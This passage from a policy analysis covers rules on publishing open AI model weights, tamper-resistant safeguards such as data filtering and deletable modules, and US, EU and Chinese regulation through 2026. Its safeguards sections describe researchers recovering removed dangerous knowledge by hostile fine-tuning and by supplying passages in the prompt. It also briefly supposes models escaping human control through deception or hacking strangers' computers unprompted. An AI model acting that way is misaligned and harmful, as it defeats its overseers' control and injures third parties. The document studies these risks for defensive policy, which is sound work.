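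Some critics objected to Law A, a ban that Amodei also opposes. Harry Godfrey, who runs the Little Tech Association, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). A startup that runs a modest open model would not be affected by a version of Law B with a high threshold.

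Masnick's argument about competition is harder to answer. He thinks developers will build the next generation of software on whichever open models are good and available, so American restrictions would ensure that they build it on foreign ones. An American test that Chinese developers ignored would have that effect for any model above the threshold. Amodei accepted that testing must be global to work and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on AI and biological weapons is possible because China has its own reasons to fear them. Until such a deal exists, his proposal would constrain only some of the developers who could publish a dangerous model.

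### Who stands to gain

Axios reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has released no open ones. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this had never been his goal. He rejected the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly.

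His other proposals would still benefit the company. A crackdown on distillation would make Claude harder to imitate. A White House official had just accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, which Moonshot denied. Critics also thought Anthropic was poorly placed to defend intellectual property, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

The signatories had interests too. Nvidia sells the chips people run downloaded models on, Meta and Mistral publish weights, and venture capital firms fund startups that cannot afford the best closed models. OpenAI and Google sell closed models, as Anthropic does, but they gave up little by signing because the letter commits nobody to publish anything. Since every side has interests, the accusations of self-interest do not help much in judging the arguments.

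The companies also did not divide neatly into cautious and permissive. On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. OpenAI had signed the open-weights letter a few days earlier.

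### Filtering the training data

Amodei wrote that testing should show whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. Reducing it depends on safeguards that still work after someone downloads the model. The most thorough published experiment on such safeguards is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford. They removed dual-use biology, knowledge that can serve medicine or weapons, from the data before training began.

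A program first searched every document for terms associated with the subject and kept those with fewer than two, about 92 per cent of the total. In the strictest version, the team discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small language model checked the documents flagged in the data for the last stage of training, and the harmless ones were kept. All the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

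The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions on harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. Someone who knew no biology could score 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice version by always picking the longest answer, so the team built stricter subsets. On one subset, where models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

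O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out of their training data. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models protected by the best techniques that developers apply after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text undid one of those techniques but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

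The defence also failed when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, because the filtered models could use it to answer the question. Adding one of the later techniques blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

This helps explain why OpenAI got so little from filtering gpt-oss. OpenAI's simulated attacker could search the web, and OpenAI used a milder filter than O'Brien and colleagues did. These conditions make for a poor test of what strict filtering can do, but they are closer to how companies and criminals are likely to behave.

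O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps much of an obstacle, because anyone who can run 100 can cheaply run thousands. They think the data may be harder to get. Producing the harmless research set and its questions cost more than $200,000, and a dangerous set might need scarcer expertise. Their models were also far weaker than the leading open ones and could pass only half the original test.

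Later results are mixed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, could retest O'Brien and colleagues' models because they had been published, and they dispute that filtering explains the resistance. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a step that actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a filtered model with a billion parameters. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much text to restore that knowledge as with filtering alone. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering has been the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but the problem of protecting open models remains unsolved.

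### Modules that a developer can delete

The research that Amodei cited came from the company AE Studio and Anthropic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their method GRAM. It puts dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model instead of keeping it out of training:

1. The developer adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject.
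2. When the model trains on ordinary text, the shared weights learn as usual.
3. When it trains on virology, say, the virology module always learns, and the shared weights learn only part of the time.
4. After training, the developer deletes the virology module or leaves it in, depending on who will use the model.

Four modules produce 16 (2⁴) versions of a model from one training run, whereas filtering would require a separate run for each version.

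Roland and colleagues measured how much a model had lost with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needed to predict the text equally well ÷ its full training

A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing. At 0.6, the model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through training.

They began with two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. The model averaged 0.95 on a topic when its module was in place, against 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. With the module deleted, the model scored 0.61 on one typical topic, against 0.65 for a model trained on filtered data. Both scores stay well above zero because a model can predict much of a story about deadlines from other children's stories.

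A more realistic experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, deletion worked much better, with a ratio of 0.60 on deleted subjects against 0.85 for filtering. This is useful because nobody can label the whole internet accurately.

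GRAM also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues describe this as a limited adversary and expect a stronger one to recover some of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

For open weights, Roland and colleagues suggest a form of partial withholding in which a developer deletes the sensitive modules and publishes the rest. Vetted laboratories would use the full model on the developer's servers, and everyone else could download a version without the virology. Nobody has shown that this works on a model people would choose to use. The largest model in the study had five billion parameters, while K3 has about 560 times as many. Across seven sizes, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the deleted subjects, which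 is encouraging. But the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones, as Roland and colleagues point out in their summary. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

So developers have a plausible way to make an open model pass a biology test, but much less that would help with hacking or alignment tests. A model that writes good software already has many of the skills needed for hacking, and Anthropic accepts that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Filtering does not seem to prevent bad behaviour either. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text. If an open model could hack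 well enough to fail a strict version of Amodei's test, its developer might have no way to make it pass.

### Google and Moonshot

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps the more capable Gemini closed. It measures danger against thresholds called critical capability levels. O'Brien and colleagues quote its warning that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might within months reach the level for giving novices harmful help. They describe Google's Gemma 3 report as one of several documents in which developers mention filtering training data without giving precise details of what they removed or how well the filter worked. Google also signed the July letter, which opposes premature restrictions but sets no threshold for withholding a future Gemma.

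Moonshot announced the release date for K3's weights in advance and met it. K3's licence mainly requires large consumer products to name the model, and companies that sell access to it to make a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of leading models such as V4-Pro. An American testing law could cover Google's next Gemma model before its release, but it could reach Moonshot's next Kimi model only through the companies that host or use it in the United States.

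## "Not at this time": the United States government since 2024

As of early December 2026, Congress had not required developers to test a model before publishing its weights. The federal government gave its fullest answer so far on when to withhold weights in July 2024, when the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, advised against restricting them "at this time". Since then, officials under two presidents have put tighter controls on closed models than on open ones, although the dangers they cite apply to both.

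### What the NTIA had to study

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and to report on their risks, their benefits and the policies that might suit them. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It gave three examples:

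- making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, in support of powerful cyberattacks
- escaping human control through deception.

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards, because users may get around them. These examples only determine which models the agency had to study and do not trigger a restriction.

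The NTIA received 332 comments and published its findings in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It limited its study to models with at least 10 billion parameters but had reservations about that threshold. People make sexual images of others without their consent using models far below that size, and some tools for designing proteins and DNA have only hundreds of millions of parameters. Size was also becoming a less reliable guide to ability. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which falls below the threshold, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

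### Three options

| Option | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the weights of some models, through bans, export controls, licences or staged release | Fewer people could adapt a model for weapons, and rival states could not build on it | Outside safety research would suffer, investment might move abroad, and other countries could go on publishing |
| Monitor the risks and prepare to respond | The government gains time to build expertise and can aim its response at specific risks | Monitoring costs money, burdens small companies and could expose trade secrets |
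| Accept or promote openness | Developers carry the lightest burden, and researchers and small businesses gain access | The government would understand the risks less well and might have to pay for the damage |

The agency chose the second option. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It judged that no model of the time, open or closed, helped people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. It called the added risk of hacking unclear. It also thought a ban would cut off much of the research that could settle the matter.

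Some commenters objected to the first option on constitutional grounds. American courts have sometimes treated open-source software as speech protected by the First Amendment, and the same protection might cover weights. The NTIA left that question to lawyers.

The agency judged all of this by marginal risk, but it wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to publish an unsafe open model. It said that both the model and the existing systems need managing, perhaps in different ways.

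### What to watch, and what might follow

The recommendation had three steps: collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act if a model crosses them. The NTIA wanted the government to watch:

- the abilities of the best closed models, as a preview of what open ones will soon do
- the time open models take to catch up
- technical warning signs, such as how well AI agents can act on the outside world
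- social warning signs, such as how widely people use a system, or how easily they can buy materials that would turn its advice into a weapon
- what happens after release, including the effects on privacy, cybersecurity and deception.

To gather this evidence, officials would fund research, standardise audits and, where they had the authority, require companies to undergo them. The audits could include closed models. For each risk, the government would keep a record of warning signs, a threshold for each sign and possible responses.

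Officials could stop a model from reaching the public in any form, or allow a hosted service but bar downloads. They could also require a licence before release or make hosting sites block restricted weights. The agency thought such measures would need significant evidence of risk, and that some dangers call for a different remedy. If a model helps people make a dangerous object, for example, controls on the raw materials may work better than controls on the model.

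### The sample decision table

The NTIA named no capability that would trigger a restriction and left the thresholds to later work by specialist agencies. It came closest in an appendix, with a worked example on the risk that AI lets more people make a weapon. In that example, officials would ask how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get.

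| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
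| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

Each entry lists what officials might restrict. "Models" means both open weights and access to closed models, for particular classes of model. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who train closed models on a developer's servers.

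Restricting models is a possible response in 11 of the 16 cases, including every case in which someone with a bachelor's degree or less could make the weapon. In two cases it is the only possible response, presumably because the law already controls the materials tightly. It is never a possible response when only people with doctorates could make the weapon.

The NTIA offered the table as an illustration that officials were not obliged to use, but it allows a rough check. OpenAI has treated some of its closed models as High in biology since July 2025. That threshold, meaningful help to a novice, is close to the table's left-hand columns, although a novice with such help may still be far from a working weapon. An official using the table could reasonably have concluded that a warning sign had appeared in closed models within a year of the report.

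### Evidence that comes too late

The words "at this time" make the advice conditional, so the government should reconsider once the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. But this may not become clear in time to act. The NTIA itself warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might emerge only after a model with the dangerous ability existed or was already public.

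Its baselines include the open models already in circulation, which makes the difficulty worse. The evidence for a restriction is therefore strongest at a different time from when the restriction would be most useful.

| Situation | Evidence officials have | What restricting weights would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| No model has the ability | Forecasts | It would stop models that nobody has shown to be dangerous |
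| A closed model has it | Tests of that model, including tests without its safeguards | It could delay the spread of the ability |
| An open model has it | Tests by anyone, and perhaps real harm | Little, because copies are circulating and the next open model adds little |

Officials can meet the condition in time only in the middle row, and there they have to act on a prediction of what an open model will do, based on a closed one. The NTIA wanted closed models audited for this reason. It called the interval before open models catch up the "policymaking runway".

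In 2024 the NTIA expected open models to match closed ones within "months or years", and most of the 2026 estimates are between four and seven months. The agency's study was published nine months after Biden's order. If the government began a similar study on the day a closed model showed a dangerous new ability, an open model would probably have the same ability before the study was finished.

Measurement is also a problem, because officials would have to show that the risks substantially outweigh the benefits, and the NTIA considered both extremely difficult to quantify. A developer who disagreed could always point to benefits that nobody had counted.

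Despite these difficulties, a government could make the condition meaningful by setting its thresholds in advance, giving an agency the power to act on them, and keeping testers ready. The NTIA recommended most of this and admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to do it. Six months later President Trump rescinded the order that had commissioned the report. Part of the plan survived in practice, as the institute that the NTIA expected to test leading models, since renamed CAISI, was comparing open models with closed ones in 2026.

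### An export rule with an exemption for open weights

On 13 January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations under export control (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). Meta now uses the same threshold in its own framework. An H100 chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so the 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI used for its larger open model come to less than 10²⁵ operations, under a tenth of the threshold.

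A company needed a licence to send the weights of such a model abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. Officials would generally presume against granting a licence, according to *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls On Export, Reexport And Transfer* (2025) by the international law firm Milbank.

The rule exempted open-weight models. According to Milbank, this reflected the government's "present assessment" of their risks and benefits. Like the NTIA's "at this time", that phrase leaves room for a different judgement later. The exemption produced some odd results. The table shows how the rule would have applied to an American company with one very powerful model.

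| What the company does with the weights | Treatment under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Stores them in its own secure data centre in Germany | No licence needed |
| Sells a copy to a Brazilian company | Licence needed, and officials would presume against it |
| Sells a copy to a Chinese company | Licence needed, and officials would presume against it |
| Publishes them for anyone in the world | No control |

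The fourth action gives the Chinese company everything that the rule denies it under the third.

The government's stated reasons did not explain why open models were exempt either. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule itself, warned that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. An open model with the same abilities could do all of that. The exemption made sense as long as the strongest models were closed, because the rule then covered those models and left alone the ones that foreigners could already download. It would have failed if an American company had published its best model.

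The threshold also moved with the open models. BIS exempted any closed model that was less powerful than the most advanced open one, even if its developer had used more than 10²⁶ operations. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, another law firm's analysis, describes the threshold as floating upwards. In effect,

threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and the operations used to train the most advanced published model

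If a Chinese company had published the world's most advanced open model, trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the controls would have stopped applying that day to an American closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶. The rule was based on marginal risk, with the best open model as the baseline, so small increases in risk could have accumulated under it.

BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for a model's ability. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), Gibson Dunn expected the bureau to raise the threshold over time. Six months earlier, the NTIA, which is in the same department, had warned that improvements in training would make any such threshold out of date, and had recommended using one only as a first filter.

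The rule never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls* (2025). The administration said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an August 2026 paper on export controls and national AI capability, found that no replacement was in place. The underlying export laws remained in force, and the Commerce Department returned to them in 2026.

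### From monitoring to promotion

In July 2025 the administration moved towards the NTIA's third option. In a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) left each developer to decide whether to publish a model and committed the government to creating good conditions for those who did. It also gave the NTIA, which a year earlier had proposed monitoring open models for danger, the task of encouraging small and medium-sized businesses to adopt them.

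The White House's case for open models was largely about influence abroad. According to FedScoop (2025), it wanted leading open models "founded on American values" and saw "geostrategic value" in them because businesses and universities around the world might come to rely on whichever open models were best. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the administration's support for open models unexpected, since some of its members worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared.

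The Action Plan still called for CAISI to evaluate the most advanced systems for national security risks. But it did not make publishing weights conditional on the results, so a developer could have released a model that did badly. The plan is also a policy statement and does not bind companies.

### The turn in 2026

The administration's attitude to AI risk changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, the closed model whose hacking ability had surprised the UK's testers, in April 2026. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials had previously spent months dismissing national security concerns and trying to override state safety laws. Several measures followed the change, with very different legal force.

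| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| June executive order on early government access | Signed, but companies take part voluntarily |
| June export restriction on Anthropic's models | Binding on one company, which restored the models on 1 July |
| Action against Chinese open models | Only reported, in July |
| Bipartisan Senate draft | Only reported, and negotiators had stalled by late September |
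| FRONTIER Act | A bill in the House, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | A bill in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft in the House |

The executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Thirty days would be enough for some tests, and the government could run them on an open-weight model before anyone could download it. But developers could decline to take part, and the order did not require a model that tested badly to stay private.

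The government soon went beyond the voluntary scheme. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the department's letter required a licence before the company could export or transfer them to any foreign person anywhere. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, covered these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

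The government could do this because the models were hosted, so Anthropic could switch them off and later back on. The same tool would work on an open model only before its release.

Even then, it is uncertain whether a ban on transfers to any foreign person would stop a company from posting weights on a public website, though read literally it would. The 2025 rule had exempted weights that were "published" as the existing export regulations define the term, and a developer might argue that publication takes a model outside those regulations. Commenters to the NTIA had already suggested a free-speech defence.

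Outsiders also cannot tell which abilities prompt the government to step in. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The NTIA had expected officials to set thresholds in advance and compare evidence with them. A secret threshold may stop a dangerous model just as well, but an open-weight developer cannot plan around it, and nobody outside the government can check whether "not at this time" still holds.

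### The July argument over Chinese models

The plans against Chinese models that the press reported in July were being discussed inside the government, and none was a published rule. Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights, American officials could still have limited what American companies did with the model, but they could no longer affect who had it. The NTIA had pointed out in 2024 that if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. It preferred international agreement on the scope of any restriction.

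Congress took up a different approach, regulating models by how advanced they are rather than where they come from. On 23 July, in the middle of the K3 dispute, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and four cosponsors from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the act as the core of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, and calls it remarkable that the sponsors turned the draft into a bill in only seven weeks. More than four months later, about the time open models take to catch up, the bill had not become law.

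The Senate moved more slowly. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November election, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

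### Three bills and public weights

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had before it by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it organise tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. These shared provisions depend on how advanced and dangerous a model is, not on whether its weights are public, so they resemble Amodei's proposal to test all sufficiently capable models more than a ban on open weights.

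| Proposal | Sponsors | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Approval required before release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for developers |

For open weights, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would be the strongest of these powers, because the regulator would decide before release, which is irreversible. Hashim and colleagues consider the requirement in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing.

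Under a licensing law, a company could win approval for a hosted service, with monitoring and account checks in place, and publish the weights a year later. The law would need a rule like OpenAI's, which treats publication as a significant change. Otherwise, approval of the hosted service would also cover the riskier release of the weights. The choice of test matters just as much. If the regulator tested models after hostile fine-tuning, the law could keep most of the strongest open models off the internet.

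The SAFE AI Act draft would reach furthest into the companies. Evaluators with direct access to a model could retrain it before publication, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, instead of relying on the company's word. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, such as breaking into a stranger's computer unprompted rather than at a criminal's request. Developers cannot monitor or stop such actions once they publish the weights, so the liability might burden open models more than hosted ones. It could also be harder to enforce for open models, because a court would have to decide whether the original developer or a later fine-tuner had caused the behaviour.

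Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If open models stay about five months behind closed ones, they will match the closed models available when the law passes more than a year before those measures apply. The law could still govern later models, but the abilities that worried officials in the summer of 2026 would probably already be free to download.

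## Exemptions and export controls: the European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act began applying to advanced models in August 2025, while the US Congress was still debating how to regulate them. The Act has no rule on withholding weights, but it exempts developers of open models from some duties unless their models are among the most capable. China is addressing the same problem through export law, with a draft list of technologies that companies would not be allowed to send abroad freely.

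### A small exemption

Under the Act, a model that can do a wide range of tasks is a general-purpose AI model. Article 53 gives developers of such models four basic duties and excuses developers of open models from two of them. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, along with information about the architecture and how to use the model, under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, interpreted this strictly in guidelines from July 2025, which exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to sign a separate agreement. Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify, although anyone can download the model.

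| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Only if it poses them | No | Yes |

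A developer that loses the exemption therefore has to do some extra paperwork. The last duty in the table matters much more to the decision to withhold weights, and it applies to both open and closed models.

### When a model poses systemic risk

Systemic risk means, roughly, large-scale danger to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the figure in Meta's framework. OpenAI's larger open model probably fell just short of the Act's threshold, at roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

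A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception to the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as benchmark scores and the number of users. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act's preamble says this notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because enforcement may be harder after release.

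Developers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, including with simulated attacks, and assess and mitigate the risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

### Whether a developer can comply and still publish

The EU AI Act does not forbid publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk. Its open-source exemption excludes such models, which would be unnecessary if the law already banned their release. But the duty to mitigate risk could amount to a ban in some cases, depending on how much mitigation is required.

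The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, fills in much of the detail. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and France's Mistral signed, Meta refused, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese company. Four of its commitments bear on public weights:

- Testers must work as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. For a downloadable model, that should include fine-tuning.
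- Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how the company plans to release the model.
- The company must protect the weights from theft until it publishes or securely deletes them.
- The company may go ahead only if it judges the remaining systemic risk acceptable.

The third commitment shows that the drafters expected some companies to publish models of this kind. The fourth comes closest to a rule for when to withhold weights, but each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. OpenAI could use its High threshold, for example, and European regulators could then use the Code to hold the company to that previously voluntary threshold.

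A developer could therefore meet these duties and publish a model that stays below the developer's own threshold after hostile fine-tuning. Publishing a model above the threshold would be difficult, as it is under Meta's and OpenAI's rules, because few safeguards survive a download. A lenient developer could set a high threshold. Regulators could challenge that, but they do not approve models in advance, and under the Code they may not see the full safety report until the day of release.

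The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this power and incident reporting are of little use once the weights are public.

Under the Code, a company also need not protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download, so the threshold rises as more capable open models are released. The American export rule of January 2025 treated closed models in much the same way.

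The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Whether a system is high-risk depends on how people use it, for instance in hiring or medical devices. The Commission's original proposal did not change the open-source exemption, the 10²⁵ presumption or the duties for models with systemic risk.

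Europe also has a strategic interest in open models. *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, from CFG, the think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, describes a market of closed American models and open Chinese ones. It warns that Europeans who adopt the Chinese models uncritically are swapping one dependency for another. This supports building European open models, though the paper also stresses their risks.

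### Xi Jinping's two messages

China's government has supported open models more strongly than Europe's institutions have. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, found that the country had gone "all in" on an open-source approach. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

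Some observers took this as a promise that Chinese developers would keep releasing weights. Webster (2026) disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Xi next spoke about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. And the phrase about open source dates from a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

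Open models benefit China by showing that its companies are close to the leaders and by attracting investors, staff and customers for Chinese cloud services. They also suit companies that cannot buy enough chips to serve all their users themselves. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, put total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion.

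Releasing open-weight models also benefits China diplomatically. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* quotes a Chinese academic article that presents the models as a "digital public good" for developing countries, with conditions attached. Lawfare compares them to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China once supplied abroad, which gave its companies a foothold in networks that customers came to depend on.

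Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and so must have found the risk tolerable. Webster doubts that the Party will close off open models once dissidents can use them, as many people expect, because Chinese platforms check users' identities, developers build some political discipline into the weights, and the best models need expensive hardware. Webster thinks the Party is more likely to act over a hacking threat to Chinese interests.

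Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, linked the talks to concern about Chinese models' hacking abilities. The options went as far as barring public release, according to another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026).

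### The October draft

The draft that followed on 16 October was much milder. In *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Companies may not export banned technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

The prohibited AI technologies include software that writes and mutates malicious code, and AI agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a state-media commentary, also lists as prohibited any model trained on "core data", the category that Chinese law treats as most sensitive for national security. Models trained on "important data", the next category down, are restricted. Both rules apply to models of any size.

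Another part of the draft restricts models with more than two trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, is over that limit, while Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion, would be well under it. Europe's presumption is based on training operations instead, so a model could be restricted in one place, both or neither, depending on its size and how long its developer trained it.

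The ministry set out how the draft would treat restricted models in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a question-and-answer text.

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an app, a website or their own software | Not a technology export |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |
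| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Published the weights before the rules | Outside the controls |

The draft covers future open releases but lets them through almost immediately. Like the American rule of January 2025, it makes giving a model to one foreign company harder than giving it to everyone. The ministry justified easier treatment for a company's own cloud abroad by saying the risk there is relatively controllable. The draft treats publication the same way, although publication is the least controllable option in the table.

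The ministry did not specify whether the easy route for open source covers technologies on the prohibited list, but nobody can get a licence for those, so publishing the weights of a model trained on core data would presumably be illegal.

The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered and went ahead with open releases within a week, according to Yuyuan Tantian. By 21 November Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. People's Daily called it the world's largest open model, so it must be at least as large as K3 and therefore over the two-trillion limit.

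CNAS saw the draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. A column in the Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argued that Beijing was not closing off the supply but was making clear that it could. The column's view has held up better so far, since the releases have continued. But even an automatic licence is a requirement that officials could later tighten. It also applies before the upload, the only time a control is useful. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues more generally that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

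### Safety and national advantage

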